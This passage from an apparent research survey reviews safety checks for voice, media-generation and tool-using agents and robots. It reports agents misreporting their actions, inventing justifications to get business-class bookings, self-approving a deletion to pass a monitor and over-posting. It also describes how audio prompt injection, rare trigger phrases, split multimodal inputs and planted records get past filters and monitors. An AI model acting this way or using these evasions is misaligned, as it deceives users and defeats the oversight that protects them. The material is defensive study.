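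The gap looks much larger in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which uses 278 customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telecom companies. A simulated customer talks to the agent, and software compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions.

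Much of that gap probably has little to do with speech. GPT-5 can reason for as long as it needs before it answers, while GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason in this way, completed only 54%. Laskar and colleagues compared each model with itself, so their figures better estimate how much speech alone lowers scores, at least for single requests read by clear synthetic voices. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) reports a gap of similar size in the developer's own test, where its speech model scored 80.39 on one benchmark and a text model of the same size scored 83.08.

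In longer tasks, one misheard word can ruin every later step. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed conversations and found that the main obstacle was confirming the customer's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them letter by letter. These errors mostly stopped the task, which is frustrating but fairly safe, whereas the same mistake in a delivery address could send a parcel to a stranger.

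Some callers face more errors than others. With varied accents, xAI's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell only from 45% to 44%. Ray and colleagues treat this result as indicative because the accents were synthetic.

Newer scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 39.8% for GPT-Realtime-2 and 52.1% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 on τ-Voice. But Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* lists a task success rate of 89.8% for GPT-Realtime-2 and 90.5% for a chain from ElevenLabs.

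### Calls made before the user has finished

People often correct themselves halfway through a sentence. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how six voice agents handle this, using 100 recordings of real speakers and simulated tools. Five of the agents were single speech models and the sixth was a chain of models. The single models called a tool before the user had stopped speaking at rates from 10.8% for GPT-Realtime to 41.6% for Grok.

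In one recording, the user asked for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changed the request to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called its tool with Rome as the destination more than two seconds before the user finished speaking. The chain also used Rome, because its recogniser finalised the first version of the sentence before the correction arrived. A monitor that compared the chain's call with its transcript would have found no mismatch, since both had Rome as the destination.

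GPT-Realtime handled 58.8% of the self-corrections properly, and the chain handled 17.6%. Lin and colleagues report 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but every score is a multiple of one seventeenth, so the scores seem to be based on 17 recordings. If so, the best and worst systems differed by seven recordings.

If an agent acts before the user has finished speaking, a search does little harm as long as the agent discards the result, but a booking can cost money. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes stored data, part of a plan or a request ready to run. A developer could let an agent look things up while the user is still talking, and hold bookings and payments until the user has finished.

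An agent's speech is also a poor guide to what it has done. Gemini Live 3.1 said nothing in 22% of the recordings, but it had called tools in 86% of those silent cases. Ray and colleagues found the opposite problem in an agent that told a customer it had updated a shipping address when it had made no tool call. These agents, like the contradictory modules in Altera's PIANO, need a monitor that compares their words with their actions.

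### Misheard consent and unrequested calls

A murmured "mm-hmm" can mean "yes" or just "I'm listening". Ray and colleagues measured how often agents correctly ignored such murmurs, along with coughs and remarks meant for someone else. xAI's agent did so 57% of the time, Google's 54% and OpenAI's 6%. An agent waiting for permission could easily mistake one of these sounds for a yes. The benchmarks don't count tool calls that resulted from misheard consent, so they don't show how common this is.

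Consent also depends on who is speaking. Xu and colleagues point out that a correctly recognised speaker may still have no authority to order the action. For example, a home assistant may recognise a child's voice, but that doesn't entitle the child to spend money.

There is very little evidence on agents that phone people without being asked. In these benchmarks, a user always speaks to the agent first. The closest evidence comes from a second set of tasks that Laskar and colleagues used, in which some requests needed no tool. GPT-Realtime-1.5 correctly identified 73.1% of these requests, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live 58.8% and Qwen3-Omni 43.9%. This suggests that voice models are too quick to use tools, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent would phone a stranger on its own.

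### Instructions in background sound

Prompt injection can also work through a microphone, which picks up other people and loudspeakers as well as the user. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents with recordings in which an attacker's instruction overlapped with the user's speech. Many of the instructions were hard for people to notice or understand. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 69.10% of the time on average.

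That is a high rate, but the agents ran in a sandbox with simulated tools, and Liu and colleagues warn that a real product wouldn't necessarily carry out the same actions. They did get selected attacks to work on a commercial smartphone. As with AgentDojo, the rate doesn't measure how often people try such attacks in ordinary life.

A plain transcript may include the attacker's words, but it doesn't show that they came from a different person, so Liu and colleagues built a defence that works on the sound itself. It separates overlapping voices and checks whether the instruction comes from the same speaker as the rest of the request. It detected up to 96% of attacks, but gave more false alarms when many people were talking. The system could ask the user to confirm a suspicious request, preferably on a screen, since a spoken "yes" would come through the same microphone as the attack.

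### What fits into a one-second pause

In Ray and colleagues' tests, the agents took about 0.9 to 1.15 seconds to react in conversation. Suppose a stranger phones a delivery company about somebody else's parcel, and the agent is about to say, "I've found the parcel you asked about. It went to 12 Mill Lane on Friday." The second sentence would give away a customer's address.

Suppose a reply is due within one second, and a chain needs 0.7 seconds to detect the end of the question, write the first sentence and start the synthesiser, which leaves 0.3 seconds for a check. (All timings in this example are invented.) A rule-based gate could probably finish in time. A guard model that takes one second would lengthen the pause to 1.7 seconds, and a person who needs five seconds to read and decide would leave the caller wondering whether the call had dropped.

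Checking each sentence separately makes this much easier. At 150 words a minute, the first sentence takes 2.8 seconds to say, which gives the guard model time to check the second and block the address. Only the first sentence needs a very fast check. A developer could also start every reply with a fixed phrase that needs no check, such as "Let me check that". Ultravox, one of the models that Lin and colleagues tested, used this kind of filler in 88% of its replies, although it also talked over users in nearly half of its turns. Checking by sentence can miss a harmful message that is spread over several sentences, each harmless by itself.

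If a company writes the script before a phone call, a person can take as long as necessary to approve it, and can also check the voice and the phone number. Prewritten scripts suit appointment reminders and recorded announcements, but they work badly in conversation because the other person may ask something the script doesn't cover. The agent then has to repeat approved lines or say something nobody has checked.

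When a single model produces sound directly, stopping the audio midway is often the only option. If the monitor runs two seconds behind the voice, the caller hears "It went to 12 Mill" from the second sentence, including nearly the whole address, before the audio stops. The developer could delay all the audio by two seconds, but then every reply would start late.

Cutting off the voice also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has redirected the parcel to the stranger's house, the new address stays in place after the call ends. Xu and colleagues treat stopping speech and cancelling an action as separate decisions, and a system needs a way to do both.

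There is usually more time to check a tool call than a spoken sentence. In Lin and colleagues' tests, users waited an average of 4.25 to 10.12 seconds for the answer they wanted, even though the simulated tools responded instantly. Another second to check a payment or a change of address would add fairly little to that wait, and the agent can tell the caller that it is still working on the request.

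## Tests of image, sound and video generation tools

### From a request to a published picture

When a user asks an assistant for a picture, the central agent typically rewrites the request as a prompt for the generator. The generator makes the picture, a filter inspects it, and the agent shows it to the user or posts it.

Suppose a user uploads photos of a candidate for mayor and a convicted fraudster, and asks for a picture of them together. The agent writes the prompt "Two men shaking hands and smiling at a restaurant table". Nothing in this prompt would fail a safety check, though a check that also receives the photos might identify the two men and detect that the scene is invented. The generator has no information about what the picture is for, and a filter that looks for nudity and blood will pass it. The harm comes when the picture reaches voters, and the call that posts it may contain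 only a file name and the caption "Lunch on Friday".

The central agent has the best chance of working out what the picture is for because it has the whole conversation, including anything the user wrote about the election. If it passes on only the prompt, later checks won't have that information.

The request, input and output checks in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) cover most of this path. OpenAI trained the model that inspects the inputs and the finished picture to reason about the company's content rules. For Images 2.5, OpenAI lists a check that analyzes the prompt and uploaded images together to detect malicious edits, which is the kind of check needed for the handshake picture. The blocking ends when the user sees the picture, so it doesn't cover what an agent does with the file afterwards.

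An output filter also has to read any text in an image. OpenAI tried to get Images 2.0 to produce infographics that would help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to be possibly useful, so OpenAI wrote an image version of its biological safety rules.

### Prompt checks and output checks, measured separately

OpenAI tested the Images 2.0 checks with prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and took the consensus. OpenAI then counted how many of the forbidden pictures each check would have caught on its own. It did this for the standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools such as web search before it draws.

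| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the output check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 pictures | 58 pictures |

The output check did better in both modes. In standard mode, it caught 129 forbidden pictures that the prompt check missed, while the prompt check caught 60 that the output check missed. Using both is worthwhile because they tend to miss different pictures. If they failed independently, about 20 pictures would get past both checks in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode, close to the actual numbers.

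Thinking mode wasn't more dangerous than standard mode, even though both checks caught a smaller share of its forbidden pictures. About 0.9% of all pictures in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode were forbidden and got past both checks. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one, so the generator produces fewer forbidden pictures. The ones that remain may be subtler, which would explain why the checks catch a smaller share of them.

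These figures leave out harmless requests that the checks would have blocked. In March 2025, OpenAI measured this wrongful blocking for image generation in GPT-4o by replaying thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the system avoided forbidden output in 97.1% of cases but wrongly refused 14.4% of permitted requests.

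For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports only the combined effect of its checks. The user would have seen a forbidden picture for 1.09% of the test prompts with one of the two new models, 1.41% with the other, and 1.64% with Images 2.0. The differences were not statistically significant.

With the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, the checks blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and 0.52% led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. For prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2%, 2.86% led to such a picture, and the rest produced safe pictures. If every blocked prompt would have led to a forbidden picture, the checks caught over 99% of the sexual pictures but only about 78% of the pictures of wrongdoing. The 78% figure is rough because, judging by the percentages, only seven pictures of wrongdoing got through. The gap is still plausible, since nudity is visible in the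 picture itself, whereas wrongdoing often depends on who is in the picture and what it is for.

### Modal aphasia

A prompt check can also fail because a model can draw some things accurately but can't describe them in writing. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found this failure in unified models, which use one network for both text and images, and named it modal aphasia.

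In one study, researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine well-known film posters from memory, and separately to describe the same posters in words. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist of details, while the descriptions failed 45%. The researchers then trained two small open-weight models on 600 portraits of invented people, each with a name. Given a name, the models drew the right face, but when asked in words about the person's hair or eyes, they did little better than guessing.

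Aerni and colleagues tested refusal training on Janus-Pro, an open-weight model, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. They first trained the model to draw feet in response to a very rare expression. They then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet, including requests with deliberate misspellings, but left the rare expression out of this training. The model refused 89% of requests that named feet but only 24% of requests that used the rare expression. The refusal training had not removed its ability to draw feet, because it could still do so when the researchers forced it to start a picture and gave it no chance to refuse.

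The researchers planted the rare expression themselves, and refusal rates varied widely between their three training runs. The experiment shows that such a gap can exist, but not how many gaps commercial products have. Aerni and colleagues compare the situation to online forums that use code words for harmful topics, since a developer may not know which words to train against.

A monitor that reads only the text of a call has a similar problem. If it has no information about what a phrase makes the generator draw, the call looks harmless, and a longer list of forbidden words helps only after somebody has discovered the phrase. Asking the model to describe the picture before it draws is also unreliable, because these models did so badly at that task. A filter on the finished picture avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt. Aerni and colleagues tested neither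 such a filter nor a separate guard model that reads the prompt.

### Video with sound from several inputs

Newer generators make video with sound from combinations of text, images, audio and video. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents 11,024 harmful requests for testing them, covering all 11 combinations of two or more of these input types.

The researchers started with written descriptions of harmful scenes, many of them from existing safety datasets. The scenes covered violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate and politically sensitive material. A language model rewrote each description as a harmless version with the same people and setting. Other models turned both versions into pictures, speech and video clips, which the researchers combined into requests. Every input was harmful in 2,350 requests, and only some inputs were harmful in 7,224. In the other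 1,450, each input was harmless alone and the harm appeared only when the generator put them together, for example because the researchers had split an event into innocent-looking fragments. Three reviewers checked the material in two rounds.

The researchers sent the requests to three open models and to Seedance2, a commercial service with its own safeguards. Three experts, each with at least four years of AI safety research experience, independently judged all 32,592 videos. They labelled a video harmful only if it showed the essential harm of the intended scene, and the majority label was used. All three agreed on 96% of the videos.

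Jiang and colleagues also tried three AI judges, which all agreed on only 62% of the videos. By majority vote, the AI judges labelled 49% of the videos harmful, while the experts labelled 76% harmful. The AI judges missed harm that came from sound and picture together, as well as harmful text and symbols in the frames. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's figures, which also depend on an automated grader, although a still picture is probably easier to judge than a video with sound.

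The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a harmful video. A dash means that the researchers did not test the combination.

| Inputs | LTX-2 | MiniMax-H3 | daVinci-MagiHuman | Seedance2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image | 87 | 77 | 81 | 37 |
| Text, audio | 89 | – | 70 | 53 |
| Text, video | 92 | 76 | – | 42 |
| Image, audio | 99 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Image, video | 92 | 75 | – | 18 |
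| Audio, video | 98 | 67 | – | 15 |
| Text, image, audio | 88 | 73 | 75 | 49 |
| Text, image, video | 85 | 79 | – | 48 |
| Text, audio, video | 84 | 81 | – | 66 |
| Image, audio, video | 93 | 70 | – | 6 |
| All four | 89 | 80 | – | 36 |
| All requests tested | 92 | 73 | 79 | 34 |

Seedance2 has the lowest overall rate partly because it returned no video for 3,804 requests, which Jiang and colleagues counted as refusals. 52% of the videos it did return were harmful.

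Seedance2 produced harmful videos for 45% of requests that included text but only 17% of those that didn't. This may be because its safeguards are stricter about pictures and sound, or because it needs written instructions to produce the intended scene, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. LTX-2, by contrast, had its highest rates for requests without text, so developers can't assume that the same type of input is the riskiest for every generator.

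Two guard models that read only text detected 32% and 36% of the harmful requests. They could not detect the 39% of requests that contained no text. Two models that could take in every kind of input detected 61% and 72%. When the researchers kept one harmful input and added harmless ones around it, detection fell from 79% to 60% for one of these models and from 73% to 56% for the other.

Jiang and colleagues then trained their own guard model, PerceptGuard, which detected 86% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 9% of 550 harmless requests. Its training data excluded the test scenes but included the same four types of attack, so it may do worse against a new type.

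### Generating is not publishing

Most tests of media tools examine the generator alone. Jiang and colleagues sent their requests straight to the video models, with no central agent to interpret or rewrite them. OpenAI tested more of the system, from the prompt to the picture on the user's screen, but started with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. Neither test measures how often an agent with an ordinary task would decide by itself to call a generator and make something harmful. Both tests also stop before publication, which matters because the handshake picture does little damage while it stays in the chat.

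*MLA-Trust* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested publishing, but with written posts instead of generated pictures. It gave 13 models control of websites and phone apps. When told to publish offensive posts on social platforms, the GPT-4o agent refused 72% of the time, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent 67%, and the agent running MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open-weight model, 20%. In another task, the agents had to write the harmful post themselves, and refusals fell to 39% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude, even though the agents were doing more of the harmful work. The paper suggests that models are worse at recognising harm when a task leaves more to their own reasoning.

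The same models refused more often in plain conversation than as agents. Across the safety tasks, GPT-4o refused 90.5% of requests as a chat model and 70.2% as an agent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 78.0% as a chat model and 57.8% as an agent. In the simulated bank and AgentHarm experiments, models also refused less once they could act with tools.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often agents did more on social media than the user had asked, such as posting too much. With no attacker involved, this happened in 30% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. The test had only 50 cases and the models are old, so the exact rates probably don't hold for current agents. Agents in actual use have also published text and images without being asked, but incident records cover generated media incompletely, partly because one registry excludes deepfakes.

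Once a picture is public, the remaining safeguards can only help people recognise it as generated. OpenAI attaches a record of the file's origin in the standard C2PA format, and for Images 2.5 it also uses SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. A newspaper that received the handshake picture could check for these marks before printing it. The marks wouldn't stop an agent from posting the picture, and few voters who saw it would think to check for them.

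## Checking whole plans: proofs and simulations

### Harmless calls that add up to harm

In the handshake picture example, calls that each looked ordinary caused harm together. This can also happen without an attacker or a forbidden request. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to start a new software project by copying a configuration file from an old one, then to publish the whole project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The file contains a private API key, which works like a password for an online service. The file-editing tool copies the key into the project, and the Git tool uploads it. The researchers, at Brown University, observed that this can happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

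A rule that checks each call separately can't solve this well, because copying a file and publishing a project are each usually harmless. The rule would have to forbid one of them outright, and Adam and colleagues expect users to disable such a restriction quickly.

Attackers can also build these chains on purpose. The STAC benchmark contains 483 recorded attack chains, each a series of benign-looking calls followed by a harmful one. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that STAC's developers report the attacks succeed more than 90% of the time.

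### A rule about what came before

A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can apply rules about the order of events. Suppose a company decides that its agent may publish an item only if a person approved that item earlier. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time and order, the rule looks like this:

```text
□ ∀x ( publish(x) → ♦ approve(x) )
```

The box means "at every point in the log", ∀x means "for every item x", the arrow means "requires", and the diamond means "now or at some earlier point".

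The table applies both this rule and a per-call rule to an invented series of five calls. The per-call rule lets the agent publish pictures only on the company's own page.

| Call | Entry in the log | Per-call rule | History rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | generate(poster-1) | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | approve(poster-1), after a person has looked at it | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | edit(poster-1), which creates poster-2 | Accept | Accept |
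| 4 | check_size(poster-2) | Accept | Accept |
| 5 | publish(poster-2) | Accept | Reject |

The monitor only has to keep a list of approved items. Call 2 puts poster-1 on the list. At call 5 the monitor looks for poster-2, doesn't find it, and blocks the call.

The x in the rule matters because a looser rule, requiring only that something had been approved earlier, would have let the edited poster through. The strict rule would also fail if the editing tool saved the new picture under the old name, because the log would then list poster-1 as both approved and published.

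Temporal rules can also include time limits. Kekatos and colleagues wrote one that allows an agent to export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. On an invented log, the same export passed the check 12 hours after consent but failed it after 48 hours.

### History rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested simpler rules on recorded runs from STAC and from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, without running any agents. They converted the tool calls into logs and fed them to MonPoly, an existing program that checks temporal rules. Each of the five rules required approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

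The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure the false alarm rate.

These results show little about the value of history, because the recordings contain hardly any approvals. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so the rules flagged every risky type of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done the same.

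Only 6 of the 483 chains in STAC contain an explicit approval. In one of them, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted something. The monitor counted the third call as an approval because of its name, even though the agent had apparently given that approval itself. It therefore raised no alarm, although the chain is an attack.

Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule that does depend on history. In the banking tasks, it flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account records. Compared with flagging every transfer, the rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but in a wider comparison the rule also reduced false alarms for 20 of the 22 models and increased them for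 none.

However, an attacker can manipulate the history. The researchers planted one line that looked like an account record and named the attacker as a payee. The rule then accepted 94% of the transfers it had flagged before. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. This blocked all the planted lines without changing detection or false alarms. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get through.

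The method guarantees that the monitor applies the written rule correctly to the log. Three other checkers, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, agreed with MonPoly on the same 347 STAC chains. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 log entries a second, so speed isn't a problem. The study can't show how blocking would affect task success, because the agents never had to respond to a blocked call. In about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the alarm came before the final harmful call, which would have left time to intervene.

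### MENTOR: from a manual to a shield

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does intervene. The system starts from a company's written manual. In the paper's example, an agent that books travel must check the distance before any booking, may not book flights for trips under 500 km, and may book business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available.

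Claude Opus 5 translates the manual once, in advance, into two kinds of rules. Order rules, such as "no booking for this route until a distance check for this route", are written in temporal logic. Argument rules limit the values in a call, such as which travel class the agent can book. If the agent proposes a forbidden value, Z3, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, can find permitted ones.

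MENTOR also treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment, and blocks any call that would leave no permitted way to finish the task. It tracks unfinished duties and prevents the agent from stopping while any remain, up to a limit on the number of calls.

These rules need structured facts, but users and many tools produce ordinary sentences, so a second language model, the labeler, turns the text into labels. It might record that the user asked for business class and gave no urgent reason, or that a route is longer than 500 km. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason to get a business-class seat. When an agent tried this under MENTOR, the shield blocked the call because the user had given no such reason.

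MENTOR's decisions follow fixed logic once the rules and labels are set, but nothing guarantees that the rules match the manual. Three model agents draft the rules and compare them with invented test cases until they agree. Anand and colleagues describe this agreement as evidence rather than proof.

The paper measures how often an agent completed a task and followed the manual in all five attempts. With the shield, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34% to 61% on airline tasks, the largest gain among the commercial models, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26% on shop tasks. The gains for open-weight models are less certain. For example, Qwen3's score without the shield on the same 47 tasks is 45% in one of the paper's tables and 28% in another.

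Part of MENTOR's improvement comes from telling the agent what to do next. AgentSpec, a rival system that only blocks actions, stopped a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 of those 13 the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR suggests making the same booking in economy.

The shield added little delay for fast models. In one set of tasks, Gemma 4 took 0.75 seconds per proposed call with the shield and 0.64 without it. Qwen3.6 slowed from 19 to 29 seconds per call in that set but was slightly faster with the shield in the other three sets, so most of the variation probably comes from the model's own reasoning time.

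Anand and colleagues also found a fault in SOP-Bench, one of the benchmarks they used. Its simulated hospital has a tool for registering patients that returns the correct answer whatever the agent enters, and its scorer checks only the tools' outputs. In 68% of the runs that counted as successes for unshielded Qwen3, the agent had entered details that contradicted its own earlier lookups. A simulation can therefore count a plan as successful even if it would fail in a real hospital.

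### LeanGuard: a machine-checked decision

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) go further in proving that the checker itself works. They write policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a call only if a permit in the policy covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the check runs without errors. If a fact is missing, LeanGuard refuses the call.

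The LeanGuard theorem states that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the written policy. Lean checks the proof when a developer builds the policy, so nothing needs to be proved while the agent is working. The theorem protects people only if every call that matters passes through LeanGuard and the facts LeanGuard receives match the real state of the system.

LeanGuard is designed to stop agents from approving their own actions. In one example, a shop's tool returns a note that the customer has already agreed to an exchange, with the price difference going to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard ignores such claims and accepts a confirmation only from a trusted screen, only for that exact exchange, and only once.

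Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on two benchmarks, τ²-bench for simulated customer service and DTap for attacks. When LeanGuard blocked a call, it showed the agent which rule the call broke.

| | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Customer-service runs in which a judge model found a violation | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| DTap attacks typed directly to the agent that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
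| DTap attacks hidden in other material that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless DTap tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

In the customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and guarded agents made none. The zero shows only that the checker worked as intended, since it blocks every call that policy forbids. The judge model's figures are more informative because it checked runs against the benchmark's full policy, including parts that nobody had translated into Lean. It still flagged violations in 6.5% of the guarded runs, though an audit showed that some of these were mistakes by the judge.

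The fall in completed customer-service tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Completion of harmless DTap tasks fell sharply because the researchers gave the agents permission to read but not to change anything. In the telecom tasks, which rarely need changes, the completion rate for harmless tasks stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55% to 2%. Elsewhere, attack success rates were low partly because the agents couldn't make the changes their tasks required.

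LeanGuard can also search for a corrected version of a refused call and prove that the policy allows it. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran this search afterwards on recorded refusals, so the agents never received the corrections.

### RoboGuard: a theorem for robot plans

A list of forbidden commands can't rule out every dangerous robot plan, because the danger depends on who and what is in the room. For example, "Go to region 2" is dangerous only if someone is standing there. The method in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes rules for each place as the robot explores it.

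RoboGuard starts with general rules from the developer, such as not harming people. A separate language model reads these rules and the robot's current map, but never the user's messages, so a user can't directly persuade it to ignore a rule. The model writes a specification for that place in temporal logic. Ordinary software then checks the robot's proposed plan against the specification step by step. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does comply.

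According to the theorem, the resulting plan always satisfies the specification, whatever plan the robot's own model proposed. This holds even if an attacker completely controls that model.

The researchers tried to make a robot do things like block an emergency exit, find a weapon or drive into someone. In simulation, the strongest jailbreak they prepared in advance succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero across 35 harmful requests. The robot completed all its safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, though there were only ten. Each check adds one language model query of about 4,300 tokens.

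The theorem was true in all of these trials, including those in which the robot did something dangerous. Ravichandran and colleagues trace the failures to incomplete specifications. In some tests, the language model had to treat a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. When they had the model write the specification without first reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

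### A proof covers the rule as written

RoboGuard's failures illustrate the main objection to all of these methods, which is that proving a plan follows a rule doesn't prove that the rule, or the label it depends on, captures the danger.

The quality of the labels can decide whether a shielded agent succeeds. On one set of 43 tasks, Anand and colleagues kept MENTOR's rules and the Qwen3 agent the same and changed only the labeler. The agent succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of the tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labeling, but on only 2% when Llama 3.1 did. Qwen3 without any shield had succeeded in all five attempts on about a third of these tasks, so it did much better alone than with correct rules and bad labels.

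Scores also depend on which model writes the rules. On another set of tasks, Qwen3 scored 64% with rules written by Claude Opus 5 and 34% with rules from a weaker model, although both models wrote their rules from the same manual.

Evidence of consent can also be wrong. In the LeanGuard tests, a separate model simulated the trusted confirmation screen and sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. In those cases, LeanGuard applied the policy correctly but relied on false information.

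A log of tool calls may leave out some of what a tool does. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes a file and also sends the file's size to a metrics service, though its description doesn't mention the second step. In the log, this looks like an ordinary local write. They propose analysing each tool's code in advance to find all its effects on files and networks, then limiting those effects while the tool runs. That would make the log more trustworthy, but a company can do this only for tools whose code it can get.

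Checks on an agent's actions can miss harm that lies entirely in its words. In customer-service and travel tasks, DTap attacks that needed only a harmful reply still succeeded 30% of the time with LeanGuard, compared with 41% without it. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of STAC cases depend on the meaning of text, which their rules don't evaluate. A history rule can require someone to approve a recording before the agent plays it, but it can't check whether the recording is a threat.

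The proofs are still useful despite this objection. When a robot with RoboGuard does something dangerous, engineers can check the specification or the map and ignore the thousands of ways someone might have tricked the planner. A written rule is also much easier for a second person to review than a model's judgement, though engineers still have to find the right rules.

### Deriving rules from possible losses

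Safety engineers answer this objection with hazard analysis, which starts from what people could lose and works backwards, instead of collecting bad calls that somebody has already thought of. In one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the analyst lists the losses, then the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then asks how each action could cause such a state: by being taken, by not being taken, by coming too early, too late or in the wrong order, or by stopping too soon or going on too long.

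Applied to the leaked API key, the analysis might go like this. The loss is that a stranger uses the company's account. The dangerous state is a public project that contains a secret. Publishing can cause that state if nobody has searched the project for secrets, or if the agent adds a file after the search. Publishing is therefore safe only if a search found nothing and the project hasn't changed since. In temporal logic:

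```text
□ ∀p ( publish(p) → ( ¬change(p) SINCE clean_scan(p) ) )
```

The part in the inner brackets means that project p has had a clean scan and has not changed since.

This is a better rule than "publish only after approval", because the user in the Brown example asked for the publication and would probably have approved it with the key still in it. The same pattern also fixes the poster rule. If publishing requires that nobody has edited the poster since its approval, saving the edited version under the old name no longer gets around the rule.

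The new rule still depends on a scanner that recognises secrets, a log that records every change, and an analyst who thought of stolen keys. Working from losses makes the analyst less likely to overlook something, because the questions are systematic, but it doesn't rule that out.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a system that automates part of this work for robots and draws on two international safety standards. Before the robot plans anything, a language model examines the user's command for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for harmful consequences. It checks the command three times, first alone, then with information about the surroundings, and then with what is known about the user. The system matches each hazard to a human-written template that gives conditions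 for preventing it.

Fixed rules then make the decision:

- SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, as when someone tells the robot to throw a knife at a person.
- It defers to a person if critical information is missing, if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, if the model is unsure about a critical hazard, or if no template fits.
- Otherwise, it accepts the command and compiles a safety contract. The contract lists conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions for particular actions, and reasons to stop immediately. Z3 checks the robot's plan against it.

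For the command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", SafeGate asks about the daughter's age before the robot moves if that information is missing and the language model marks it as critical. A system that can only accept or reject commands would have to decide without it.

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 expert-labelled commands for handling objects, moving around and assisting people, and also in 30 simulated household scenes and on a physical robot. They report that SafeGate accepted significantly fewer defective commands than the systems they compared it with, and still accepted most of the harmless ones. Deferrals complicate such comparisons because a person must answer a question each time, so the share of harmless commands that SafeGate defers matters as much as the share it rejects.

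SafeGate's weak point is its last rule, which accepts a command when none of the others applies. The system stops and requests clarification when the language model detects a hazard that has no template. But if the model misses a hazard entirely, that hazard triggers none of the earlier rules, and the robot goes ahead with a contract that doesn't mention it.

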